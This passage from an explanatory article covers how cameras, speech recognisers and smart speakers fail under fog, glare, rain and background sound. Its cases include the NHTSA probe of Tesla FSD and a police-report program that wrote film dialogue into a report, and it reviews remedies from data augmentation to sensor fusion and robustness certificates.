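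On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a second stage, an engineering analysis. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and it estimated that 3,203,754 vehicles had the system, up from about 2.4 million. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. The true count may be higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD switched on.

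In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect in FSD as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It now alleges that the monitor fails to detect the degraded view and to warn the driver appropriately. Even when FSD misses a car in fog, the driver can avoid a crash if the monitor warns them early enough to brake.

A warning can easily come too late. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

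$$30 \times 1.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 109 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The warning must therefore come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle. A driver who has stopped watching the road would probably need longer.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA writes that the data raise concerns but does not say it has found a defect. The engineering analysis could lead to a recall, as Transport Topics reported, but could end without one.

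### Tesla's update and its claim about glare

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it sent NHTSA its report on that crash. Tesla concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had already had it. Tesla apparently doesn't expect that it would have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

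Tesla also claimed to investors in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on the investor call that the technique bypasses the processor that normally turns a camera sensor's raw readings into a picture. NHTSA mentions Tesla's claim about glare, without endorsing it, in the document that closed the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

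This could plausibly help, because processing can turn two different bright values into the same white even when the raw readings differ. But it can't recover detail once light has saturated the sensor. It also can't restore light that fog or dust scattered before it reached the camera, although finer brightness steps might preserve some faint contrast. Outsiders cannot yet check how well it works on the road.

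### The records NHTSA has requested

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter containing 24 requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked for a technical description of photon counting, the tests behind it, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. The agency also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

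Many of the requests would help to locate the failure. NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the monitor takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and how much more time passes before an alert. For two versions of the monitor, it asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the monitor failed to detect poor visibility or raised a false alarm.

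Even when a monitor detects a problem, the driver may not notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it had studied their effect on drivers. It also asked about updates that reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether they make the system miss more real hazards.

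The investigation will probably reveal less about rain, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility in its letter as circumstances the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain, just as headlights may deal with darkness. Wipers can clear drops from the windscreen in front of a camera, but they don't affect spray from a lorry or reflections on a wet road.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way. No defect finding or recall had emerged from it by then.

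### Film dialogue in a police report

In December 2025, a program that drafts police reports wrote that an officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. FOX 13 News reported the case in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the officer's body camera and the report-writing software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background.

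The police were testing two such programs, Code Four and Draft One. FOX 13 News did not say which one wrote the sentence about the frog. Two later accounts, *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into* (Sims) and *AI-generated police report says officer turned into frog* (Lee, 2026), say Draft One wrote it, but neither gives a source. Sims adds that the officer caught the error before submitting the report.

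The two programs use different inputs, so it matters which one made the mistake. According to Sims, Draft One transcribes the body camera's audio and passes the text to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which writes the report. Draft One therefore has no visual evidence that the officer is still human. Code Four also uses the video, so if it wrote the sentence, it had that evidence and failed to use it.

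The speech recogniser may have transcribed the film's dialogue correctly, perhaps with a word error rate of zero. In that case, the transcript was not hallucinated, and the mistake came afterwards, when the language model treated the dialogue as part of the incident. The recogniser could also have garbled the dialogue first. None of these news reports quotes the draft or the transcript, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

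FOX 13 News watched the department stage a traffic stop with no film in the background, and the software's draft was fairly normal but still contained errors that needed correcting. Keel said the software saved him six to eight hours a week, and the department planned to keep using a program of this kind. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) reports that departments elsewhere in the United States, from San Francisco to Georgia, are trying similar tools.

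Any officer who reads the draft will notice an error like the frog in the Heber City case. A line from a crime drama, such as "he reached for his gun", would be much easier to miss because it could look like an ordinary part of the report. The Heber City error came to light partly because it was absurd, so the case is weak evidence of how often officers catch plausible errors.

### Smart speakers that television wakes

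Background speech also affects smart speakers, loudspeakers with a built-in voice assistant. A small program on the device listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and starts sending sound to the company's servers when it detects one. If similar-sounding words on television trigger the program, the speaker may record people who weren't speaking to it.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television shows near several smart speakers, in two rounds, and counted how often the speakers activated when nobody had said the wake word. In the worst cases, this happened 0.95 times per hour. At that rate, a television on for four hours a day would wake the speaker nearly four times a day. For some devices, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a few sentences.

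In *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played television shows, news and other recordings to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of sounds that woke them by accident. "Unacceptable" and "election" could wake Alexa, and "a city" could wake Siri. The researchers also used a pronouncing dictionary to search for words that sound like a wake word, which is closer to an adversarial test than playing ordinary television is.

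A stricter detector would miss more real wake words, so many smart speakers run a sensitive detector on the device and check its result with a larger model on the company's servers. The second check can end a false activation quickly, but by then the speaker has sent some audio out of the home.

These experiments no longer reflect current performance, since companies have replaced both the devices and their software. The legal consequences continued for years, and around the start of 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a US class action over recordings from accidental Siri activations. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't establish how often such recordings occurred.

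### What can a case report show?

A case report can show that a failure happens outside a laboratory and what follows from it. In Heber City, background dialogue passed through a chain of programs and became a false statement in a draft police report. The case also shows that an officer's review can matter. A laboratory test of the recogniser alone would probably have missed this error, especially if the transcript was accurate.

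Case reports can't show how often a failure happens unless someone also counts the occasions when it could have happened. Nine crashes with FSD in poor visibility would be 0.9 per million miles if the cars had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, but only 0.009 per million if they had driven a billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for its mileage in fog or glare, so the requested figures would not be enough to calculate the crash rate in poor visibility.

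Dubois and colleagues could calculate a rate because they knew how many hours of television they had played. But their figure applies to television played near the smart speakers they tested in 2020, not to ordinary conversation at home. For FSD, a fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions, since they crash in glare and fog too.

Identifying the part that failed is often just as hard. In a crash in fog, the vision model may have missed the car ahead, the monitor may have classified the view as good enough, or the driver may have ignored a warning. More than one of these can happen at once. NHTSA has asked for vehicle logs, video, and the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, which could help show which failures occurred.

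Investigators sometimes don't know whether the system was on during a crash. Digital Trends describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving switched on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active at the time of the collision. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene. Bright lights can impair a camera, but nobody had established that they did so in this crash.

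### Hazards without a fault or an attacker

A low sun can hide the car ahead from a camera even when the camera is intact and its software runs as written. For road vehicles, the international standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the title *Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks.

ISO 21448 distinguishes a functional insufficiency, a weakness in what a system is designed to do or how well it does it, from a triggering condition that exposes the weakness. A vision model that needs strong contrast has an insufficiency, and fog can trigger it. Developers who follow the standard identify such combinations, assess the possible harm, and change the design or restrict where the system may operate. They then test the system against known hazards and in varied driving that might reveal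 new ones. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and a good process doesn't prove that the remaining risk is small.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Fog and background speech seem to fit this wording, although the article names neither. A separate paragraph covers attacks, including adversarial perturbations, so developers must consider ordinary disturbances even if an attack is unlikely.

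These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle rules. The European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes those rules. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence, but it doesn't name programs that draft reports. The software used in Heber City might therefore fall outside Article 15 too if a European police force used it.

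## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Most remedies make a model better in some conditions and worse, slower or more expensive in others. The most common remedy is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the examples, such as copies with rain or noise added. Each copy keeps its original label, so developers don't have to label the copies themselves.

### Training on altered pictures

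The method that *AugMix* (2019) introduced doesn't imitate weather at all. For each training picture $x$, a program makes several copies and alters each with its own short chain of simple operations, such as a rotation followed by a shift. It averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is the copy that chain $i$ produces, the weights $w_i$ add up to one, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Variety matters because networks tend to memorise a fixed set of alterations. One long chain could produce as much variety but would soon make the picture unrecognisable.

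Training also includes a consistency penalty, which grows with the differences between the network's probabilities for the original picture and for two mixed versions. On corrupted pictures, AugMix cut the error rate from 28.4% to 12.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 54.3% to 37.8% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. *AugMix* describes the extra computation as limited, although the penalty triples the number of pictures the network processes in training. After training, the network runs as fast as before.

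Developers can prepare a network for particular weather with a learned weather model, a separate network that turns a clear picture into a snowy or rainy one. The model also takes a short list of numbers $z$, which control how the weather looks. It learns from example pictures, so nobody has to write rules for drawing rain streaks or snowflakes.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared these methods on 14 kinds of traffic sign. They trained small networks on 19,610 clear pictures, each with one altered copy, and tested them on 3,334 pictures at each of five levels of snow and rain. They chose the weather settings $z$ in three ways. The first, which takes the least computation, draws one setting at random. The second draws ten and keeps the one that produces the largest error. The third, which takes the most computation, searches for a difficult setting in ten steps, each changing $z$ in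 the direction that increases the network's error. The last two therefore produce adversarial perturbations that look like ordinary weather.

The table shows the results at the highest level of snow and rain. The weather models also produced weather at that level during training.

| Training | Accuracy, snow | Accuracy, rain | Calibration error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | below 70% | 57.9% | over 30 points |
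| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% | 54.6 points |
| Weather model, random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% | 20–22 points |
| Weather model, worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% | 20–22 points |
| Weather model, ten-step search | 75.8% | 62.8% | 20.6 points |

AugMix did worse than no augmentation. The test was somewhat unfair because the researchers left out AugMix's consistency penalty, and its operations include nothing like rain. The weather models helped with snow but only slightly with the heaviest rain, where their main benefit was better calibration. Even then, a network with 62.8% accuracy and a calibration error of about 20 points is far too overconfident.

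Training on milder rain worked better. Networks trained on level 2 reached 66.1% in the heaviest rain with the random draw and 70.2% with the ten-step search. Perhaps the heaviest simulated rain hides so much of a sign that the network learns little from it. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the random draw saves a great deal of computation without a statistically significant drop in performance. But in their own test, the drop in accuracy in rain was significant. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one in the heaviest rain would arise by chance only 1.6% of the time. Networks took the longest to train with the ten-step search. The study covers only one small network design and one collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

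### Training on noisy speech

For speech, a program can mix recorded noise into the training examples at various signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). In *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) did this for Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with tens of millions of speakers each. They fine-tuned four versions of Whisper on about 60 hours of read speech per language, either clean or mixed with 24 kinds of background sound, and tested the models with eight other kinds. The table gives word error rates in per cent for two of the versions.

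| Language and model | Further training | Clean | High SNR | Low SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundanese, medium | clean | 4.0 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| Sundanese, medium | noisy | 5.5 | 8.6 | 56.2 |
| Sundanese, large-v3 | clean | 3.7 | 6.6 | 79.9 |
| Sundanese, large-v3 | noisy | 4.1 | 5.9 | 41.4 |
| Javanese, medium | clean | 25.4 | 33.9 | 225.4 |
| Javanese, medium | noisy | 26.9 | 32.4 | 111.9 |
| Javanese, large-v3 | clean | 21.1 | 28.5 | 100.8 |
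| Javanese, large-v3 | noisy | 22.5 | 27.1 | 115.0 |

Noise training raised the error rate on clean speech by 0.4 to 4.7 points for all four versions in both languages. At low SNR it lowered the rate in six of the eight cases, often by a lot, but the two largest versions got worse in Javanese. Most of the improved transcripts would still be useless, since even the best has four errors for every ten words. Noise training is therefore worthwhile for a recogniser that will often be used in loud noise, but it would make one used in a quiet office slightly worse.

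Pranida and colleagues also tried SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency in the spectrogram and needs no recorded noise. For large-v3, it lowered the error rate at low SNR from 100.8% to 88.5% in Javanese and from 79.9% to 67.6% in Sundanese, while raising the error rate on clean speech by only about 0.3 points. All the experiments together took more than 240 hours on graphics processors, much less than training a recogniser from scratch would take.

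### Conditions absent from training

The eight kinds of sound in the Indonesian test were not in the recognisers' training data, so noise training can help with unfamiliar noises. But those sounds came from the same collection as the training noise, and the researchers mixed them in the same way. For pictures, the evidence on new conditions is less encouraging. *VITA* (2022) cites a 2018 finding that networks trained on one kind of pixel noise failed on another, although people couldn't tell the two apart.

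*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) compared many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations, and measured how similar each set of altered training pictures was to each corruption in the test. Greater similarity strongly predicted a lower error rate, even when only a small fraction of the training pictures resembled the test corruption. A method can therefore do well on a benchmark because its alterations happen to resemble the benchmark's corruptions, and then do badly on corruptions that resemble neither.

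Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) are more optimistic in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained networks on clean pictures first and then on clean and altered copies together, using one of six alterations such as blur, occlusion or pixel noise, but not rain or fog. To compare the alterations fairly, they set each to a strength that lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about ten points. They report better results even on alterations that were not used in a network's training, and accuracy on clean pictures also rose for two of their six image collections.

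These findings can all be true because some conditions have more in common than others. Training with pixel noise made Ford and colleagues' Inception network perform worse in fog, but training on night scenes helped a street-scene model perform better in fog.

A larger and more varied training set makes it less likely that a condition is new to the model. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, many of them noisy, and it handles moderate noise without any special training. But a large training set doesn't help with conditions it hardly covers. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 78.9% on clean Sundanese before Pranida and colleagues trained it further on 60 hours of Sundanese speech, which reduced the rate to 3.7%. Similarly, a developer whose cameras will work in wet snow may gain more from a few thousand pictures of wet snow than from millions of other photographs. However,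 collecting and labelling those pictures is slow, as it was for ACDC.

### Adjusting the model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The simplest version replaces the clear-weather averages stored in a network's batch normalisation layers with averages from recent pictures. Benz and colleagues showed that this recovers part of the accuracy lost to corruption and requires almost no computation. However, it needs a suitable group of pictures.

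The car with the dark door and the light panel shows what can go wrong. Suppose half of the recent pictures were taken in clear air and half in fog, as might happen when the camera moves in and out of fog banks. The combined mean is about 0.53 and the standard deviation about 0.20.

| Surface | With averages from its own weather | With averages from the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Door, clear air | −1 | −1.7 |
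| Panel, clear air | +1 | +0.4 |
| Door, fog | −1 | +0.3 |
| Panel, fog | +1 | +1.0 |

With the mixed averages, the next layer receives almost the same value for a dark door in fog as for a light panel in clear air. Small groups cause a similar problem, because the average of a few pictures depends on what they show as well as on the weather. A car waiting behind a white lorry records many pictures, but they are nearly identical and give a poor estimate of the street's average brightness.

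Many methods go further and change some of the network's learned numbers. With no correct labels to learn from, they usually minimise the entropy of the network's answers,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. The entropy is 0.67 when two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 when they have 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering it makes the network more decisive, which helps if the leading label is usually right. If the leading label is wrong, the same step strengthens the error. The lowest possible entropy even belongs to a useless network that gives every picture the same label with complete confidence.

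In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted a network to noisy CIFAR-10 pictures with TENT, a well-known method that minimises entropy. The calibration error tripled, although the noise stayed the same throughout. Changing conditions can also reduce accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, a ResNet-50 with TENT classified 52.7% correctly when it was given one corruption at a time and 45.7% when the corruption kept changing. On ImageNet-C, changing the corruption made little difference (36.3% and 37.5%).

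Nam and colleagues then built a method for judging which of the adapted network's answers to trust. It takes the output of the network's first layer and randomly changes the mean and spread of each channel, which roughly imitates a change in lighting or contrast but leaves the shapes intact. It does this 20 times and counts how often the answer stays the same. The method then makes 20 versions with distorted shapes but the original mean and spread. If the answer survives those too, the network is evidently paying little attention to what the picture shows. The final confidence is

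$$\text{confidence} = \gamma_{\text{style}} \times (1 - \gamma_{\text{content}})$$

where each $\gamma$ is the share of versions that keep the original answer. If 18 of the 20 versions with changed lighting keep it and 4 of the 20 with distorted shapes do, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

Across three collections of corrupted pictures, the new method's reported calibration error is 13 points lower than that of existing methods. That gap is an average over four rivals, two of which did very badly. The gap with the best rival is more useful, and it is nearer 7 points. In the averages for each collection and type of stream, the calibration error is about 8 points for the new method and 14 for that rival. The method doesn't correct any answers, and it needs about 40 extra runs through nearly the whole network for each picture. With five versions of each kind instead of 20, the calibration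 error still stayed below 10 points. A picture that gets the same wrong label under every change of lighting would still get high confidence.

### Cleaning the input first

Developers can leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to remove the rain or noise from its input. In a video, a rain streak usually covers a pixel for only one frame, so a program can replace each pixel's brightness with its median over neighbouring frames. If a pixel has the values 0.30, 0.31, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.29 in five consecutive frames, the median is 0.30 and the streak disappears. This works for a fixed camera and a still scene, but in a moving car the same pixel shows a different part of the street in each frame. For single pictures, developers usually train a network to turn rainy pictures into clear ones, using pairs of clear and artificially rainy pictures.

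A network that removes rain from images can only guess what was behind a streak or a drop, and it may remove thin bright objects that resemble rain, such as a railing. It can also miss rain's main effects on a picture, because rainy photographs like those in nuScenes have no visible streaks to remove.

The equivalent for sound is speech enhancement. Many enhancers multiply each cell of the spectrogram by a number, usually between 0 and 1, that is small where the program estimates mostly noise. The result can sound much cleaner. But the program receives only the noisy recording, so it can't add information about what the speaker said. It can help a recogniser only by putting the remaining information in a form the recogniser handles better. If a weak "f" lies under stronger noise, a multiplier of 0.1 makes both 20 decibels (dB) quieter. A listener prefers the result because it has less hiss,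 but the recogniser loses a faint trace of the consonant and receives a gap unlike anything in its training data.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested MetricGAN+, a popular speech enhancer trained to raise two scores that predict how good and how intelligible speech sounds to people. They recorded 500 mock medical consultations in Indian English, added three kinds of noise at three strengths each, and had four recognisers transcribe every version with and without enhancement. The table gives word error rates in per cent, ignoring differences in how the same number or unit is written.

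| Recogniser | Hospital noise, 10 dB | The same, enhanced | Strongest random noise | The same, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 51.1 |
| Parakeet | 10.9 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 57.8 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 22.5 |

Enhancement increased the errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including the recordings with no added noise, where it added between 1.3 and 3.2 points. The researchers work for EkaCare, the company behind Parrotlet-a, but that doesn't obviously explain why enhancement hurt the other three recognisers. A more important limit is that they tested only one enhancer and only artificial mixtures. Their result matters even to people who have never chosen an enhancer, because phones and many operating systems suppress noise by default.

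A simple correction is to add some of the original recording back. *Lightweight Front-end Enhancement for Robust ASR via Frame Resampling and Sub-Band Pruning* (2025) gives the formula for this, called observation adding:

$$s = \omega\, s_{\text{noisy}} + (1-\omega)\, s_{\text{enhanced}}$$

With $\omega = 0.2$, a consonant that the enhancer deleted completely comes back at a fifth of its original amplitude. That is only 14 dB quieter, a modest change on the logarithmic scale that recognisers use.

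Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*, built an enhancer with a small network that chooses $\omega$ for each recording. They left Whisper unchanged and tested it on real recordings from CHiME-4, made with a tablet in noisy places. Blending reduced the word error rate of Whisper tiny from 35.0% to 26.1%, of the medium version from 8.6% to 8.1%, and of the large version from 6.69% to 6.24%. For the large version, the enhanced signal without blending gave 6.60%, barely better than no enhancement, and an older enhancer raised the error rate to 7.56%.

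The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Shen and colleagues trained their enhancer on speech and noise chosen to suit the test, whereas Chondhekar and colleagues used an off-the-shelf one. The benefit was also large only for the smallest recogniser, which had the most errors to remove. Enhancement can do little for a strong recogniser and may make it much worse, so it is worth comparing transcripts with and without enhancement before adopting it. The blended enhancer needs little computing power, with under a million adjustable numbers and 0.58 billion multiplications per second of sound. But it chooses $\omega$ from the whole recording, so it can't yet be used for live captions without a delay.

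### Suppressing invented text

None of these remedies deals directly with hallucinated transcripts. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these hallucinations inside Whisper large-v3. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, components that control how much each earlier token influences the next. They switched off one head at a time, across all layers, while Whisper processed 8,732 short clips of city sounds. Three heads mattered most. With all three off, the share of clips with invented text fell from 99.97% to 24.1%, but Whisper also made more mistakes on speech.

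They therefore switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts.

| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Clips with invented text | Word error rate, easier speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
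| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining the whole decoder on recordings without speech made it output nothing even when someone was speaking. Retraining only three attention heads almost completely avoided this. It also made long invented transcripts rarer, with outputs of more than five tokens falling from 742 to 91. The 15.51% figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same clips to choose the heads and the amount of training.

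Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, leave all of Whisper's learned numbers alone. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and discards its transcript if this exceeds 60%. The estimate is often too low, so invented text gets through. The researchers collected the decoder's internal values for recordings without speech, some where Whisper invented text and some where it correctly wrote nothing, and calculated the main directions in which the two groups differ. In use, a program removes those directions from the internal values $h$:

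$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of $B$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of them to remove. If $h$ were (3, 4) and the only direction were (0, 1), full removal would leave (3, 0). For large-v3, four directions in one layer were enough. After the removal, Whisper gives a higher estimate that nobody is speaking and discards more of the invented text.

Always removing the directions cut the average share of clips with invented text from 31.3% to 2.4% across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds. A "gated" version, which removed them only when Whisper had already detected some sign that nobody was speaking, cut it to 3.7%. The table shows how much worse this made large-v3 at transcribing speech, along with the result of a separate speech detector that cuts out the silent parts beforehand.

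| Method | Clips with invented text | Word error rate, easier / harder speech | Speech wrongly discarded, easier / harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 47.2% | 4.1% / 5.9% | 0.04% / 0% |
| Always remove | 0.9% | 13.0% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 11.5% |
| Gated removal | 4.1% | 6.2% / 6.6% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Separate speech detector | 5.2% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 0% / 0% |

Based on these figures, the separate detector looks like the best choice for most uses, since it removes nearly as much invented text as the gated version and loses no speech. Wang and colleagues are less convinced by detectors, citing a test in which Silero VAD correctly classified only 61% of noise clips from a standard collection. Results depend on the detector and on where it is used, since even a good one fails in loud babble.

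Calm-Whisper's rates aren't directly comparable with these. On the same city sounds, the original Whisper invented text for 99.97% of the clips in the Calm-Whisper study and 76.1% in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's, probably because only the second study used Whisper's own rule for discarding transcripts. Both studies used clear audiobook recordings to measure how much their methods harmed speech recognition. The harm might be greater for a quiet voice in a noisy kitchen, which is closer to the sounds that these methods suppress. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest that a system could mark doubtful passages for a person to check instead of deleting them.

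### Radar, lidar and more microphones

A different kind of sensor can supply information that the camera has lost. Car radar sends out radio waves about 4 mm long and measures the echoes, which give the distance and speed of an object. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than the wavelength and scatter the waves very little, but raindrops are close to the wavelength in size and weaken the signal. In a downpour of 50 mm per hour, the signal loses very roughly half of its power on the way to a car 100 m away and back. Radar also shows less detail than a camera. The beam from an antenna 10 cm wide is about 2 m across at a distance of 50 m, so the radar may not separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them. It also can't detect the text on a sign or the color of a traffic light.

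Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light and gives a much sharper picture of shapes, by day or night. But its wavelength is close to that of visible light, so fog scatters it about as strongly, and each pulse has to pass through the fog twice. The share that gets through is therefore $e^{-2\beta d}$, instead of $e^{-\beta d}$ for a camera. In the example fog with a visibility of 150 m, 37% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches a camera, but only 14% of a laser pulse remains after the round trip. At 100 m the shares are 14% and 2%. Droplets close to the lidar can also send back echoes that look like an obstacle.

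The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether both fail at the same time. If a camera and a radar each miss one car in ten, independently of each other, they both miss the same car one time in a hundred. If the same weather causes all of their misses, that rises to one in ten. A camera and a lidar in fog are closer to the second case, as were sight and sound in the tests by Maharana and colleagues, where the rain affected both at once. Extra sensors also add false alarms, and the car needs a rule for when the radar registers an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, because braking every time would be dangerous too.

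Several microphones help because a voice reaches them at slightly different times. With microphones 10 cm apart, the difference is up to 0.3 milliseconds. A program can shift the recordings so that the wanted voice lines up and then add them, a technique called beamforming. With $M$ microphones, the voice's power grows by a factor of $M^2$, while noise that is unrelated from one microphone to the next grows only by a factor of $M$. The gain in SNR is therefore

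$$10 \log_{10} M \text{ dB}$$

or 6 dB for four microphones. That could be valuable in a crowd, where 5 dB less babble more than halved Whisper tiny's errors.

Adding together recordings from several microphones often reduces noise less in practice than in theory. Low-pitched noise is nearly the same at neighbouring microphones, so adding the recordings strengthens it almost as much as the voice. The program must also know the speaker's direction, which is hard to determine when the speaker walks around the room or sits in front of someone else who is talking. Wind noise differs from one microphone to the next, so adding the recordings reduces it, but a strong gust can overload all the microphones.

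### What a certificate proves

Tests can only sample the conditions a model will meet. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's answer for a given input stays the same under every change of a specified kind. A formula with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, must describe that kind of change. For haze the parameter might be the transmission, from 100% down to 50%, and for blur it might be the width of the blurring disk.

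The toy classifier with a minivan score of $0.1x$ and a fountain score of $8 - 0.1x$ shows how such a proof works if haze multiplies the contrast $x$ by the transmission. Picture A has a contrast of 90 in clear air, so at transmissions between 50% and 100% its contrast lies between 45 and 90. Its minivan score is then at least 4.5 and its fountain score at most 3.5, so no haze in that range can change the label. Picture B has a contrast of 46 in clear air. At a transmission of 50% its contrast falls to 23, which gives a minivan score of 2.3 and a fountain score of 5.7, so the label changes to fountain. Picture B's label can be certified only for thinner haze, with a transmission above about 87%.

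For a neural network, a program does the same calculation layer by layer, working out the lowest and highest value each internal number can take anywhere in the range and passing these limits to the next layer. The limits are usually wider than necessary. If one layer subtracts a value from an identical copy of itself, the result is always zero, but a program that uses only the limits of the two values, 0 and 1, will calculate a range of −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over many layers, so the program often fails to certify an answer that would never change. Tighter limits take much more computation, which is one reason certificates are easier to obtain for small networks than for the large ones in current use.

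Another method gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty. It runs the model on thousands of copies of a picture with random parameter values, takes the most frequent answer, and calculates how far the parameters can move before a different answer could become the most frequent. The guarantee applies to the most frequent answer, so the system must also do thousands of runs for each picture once it is in use, which is a heavy load for a car's computer.

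Like a consistency score, a certificate shows that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. It also covers only the picture that the developers checked. They can try to certify 1,000 test pictures and report the share that passed, but they again need statistics to estimate how well that share applies to future pictures.

The proof also applies only to changes that follow the formula. Koschmieder's law is a simplification, so a certificate for simulated haze doesn't strictly cover any real foggy photograph. Rain is much harder to describe, because every drop differs. Even with just four numbers per streak, 1,000 streaks need 4,000 parameters, and the limits on the network's internal values would probably become too wide to prove anything. Allowing every pixel to change by some amount wouldn't solve this, because a raindrop on the lens can turn a dark pixel almost white, and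 an allowance that large would also include pictures in which the van has disappeared.
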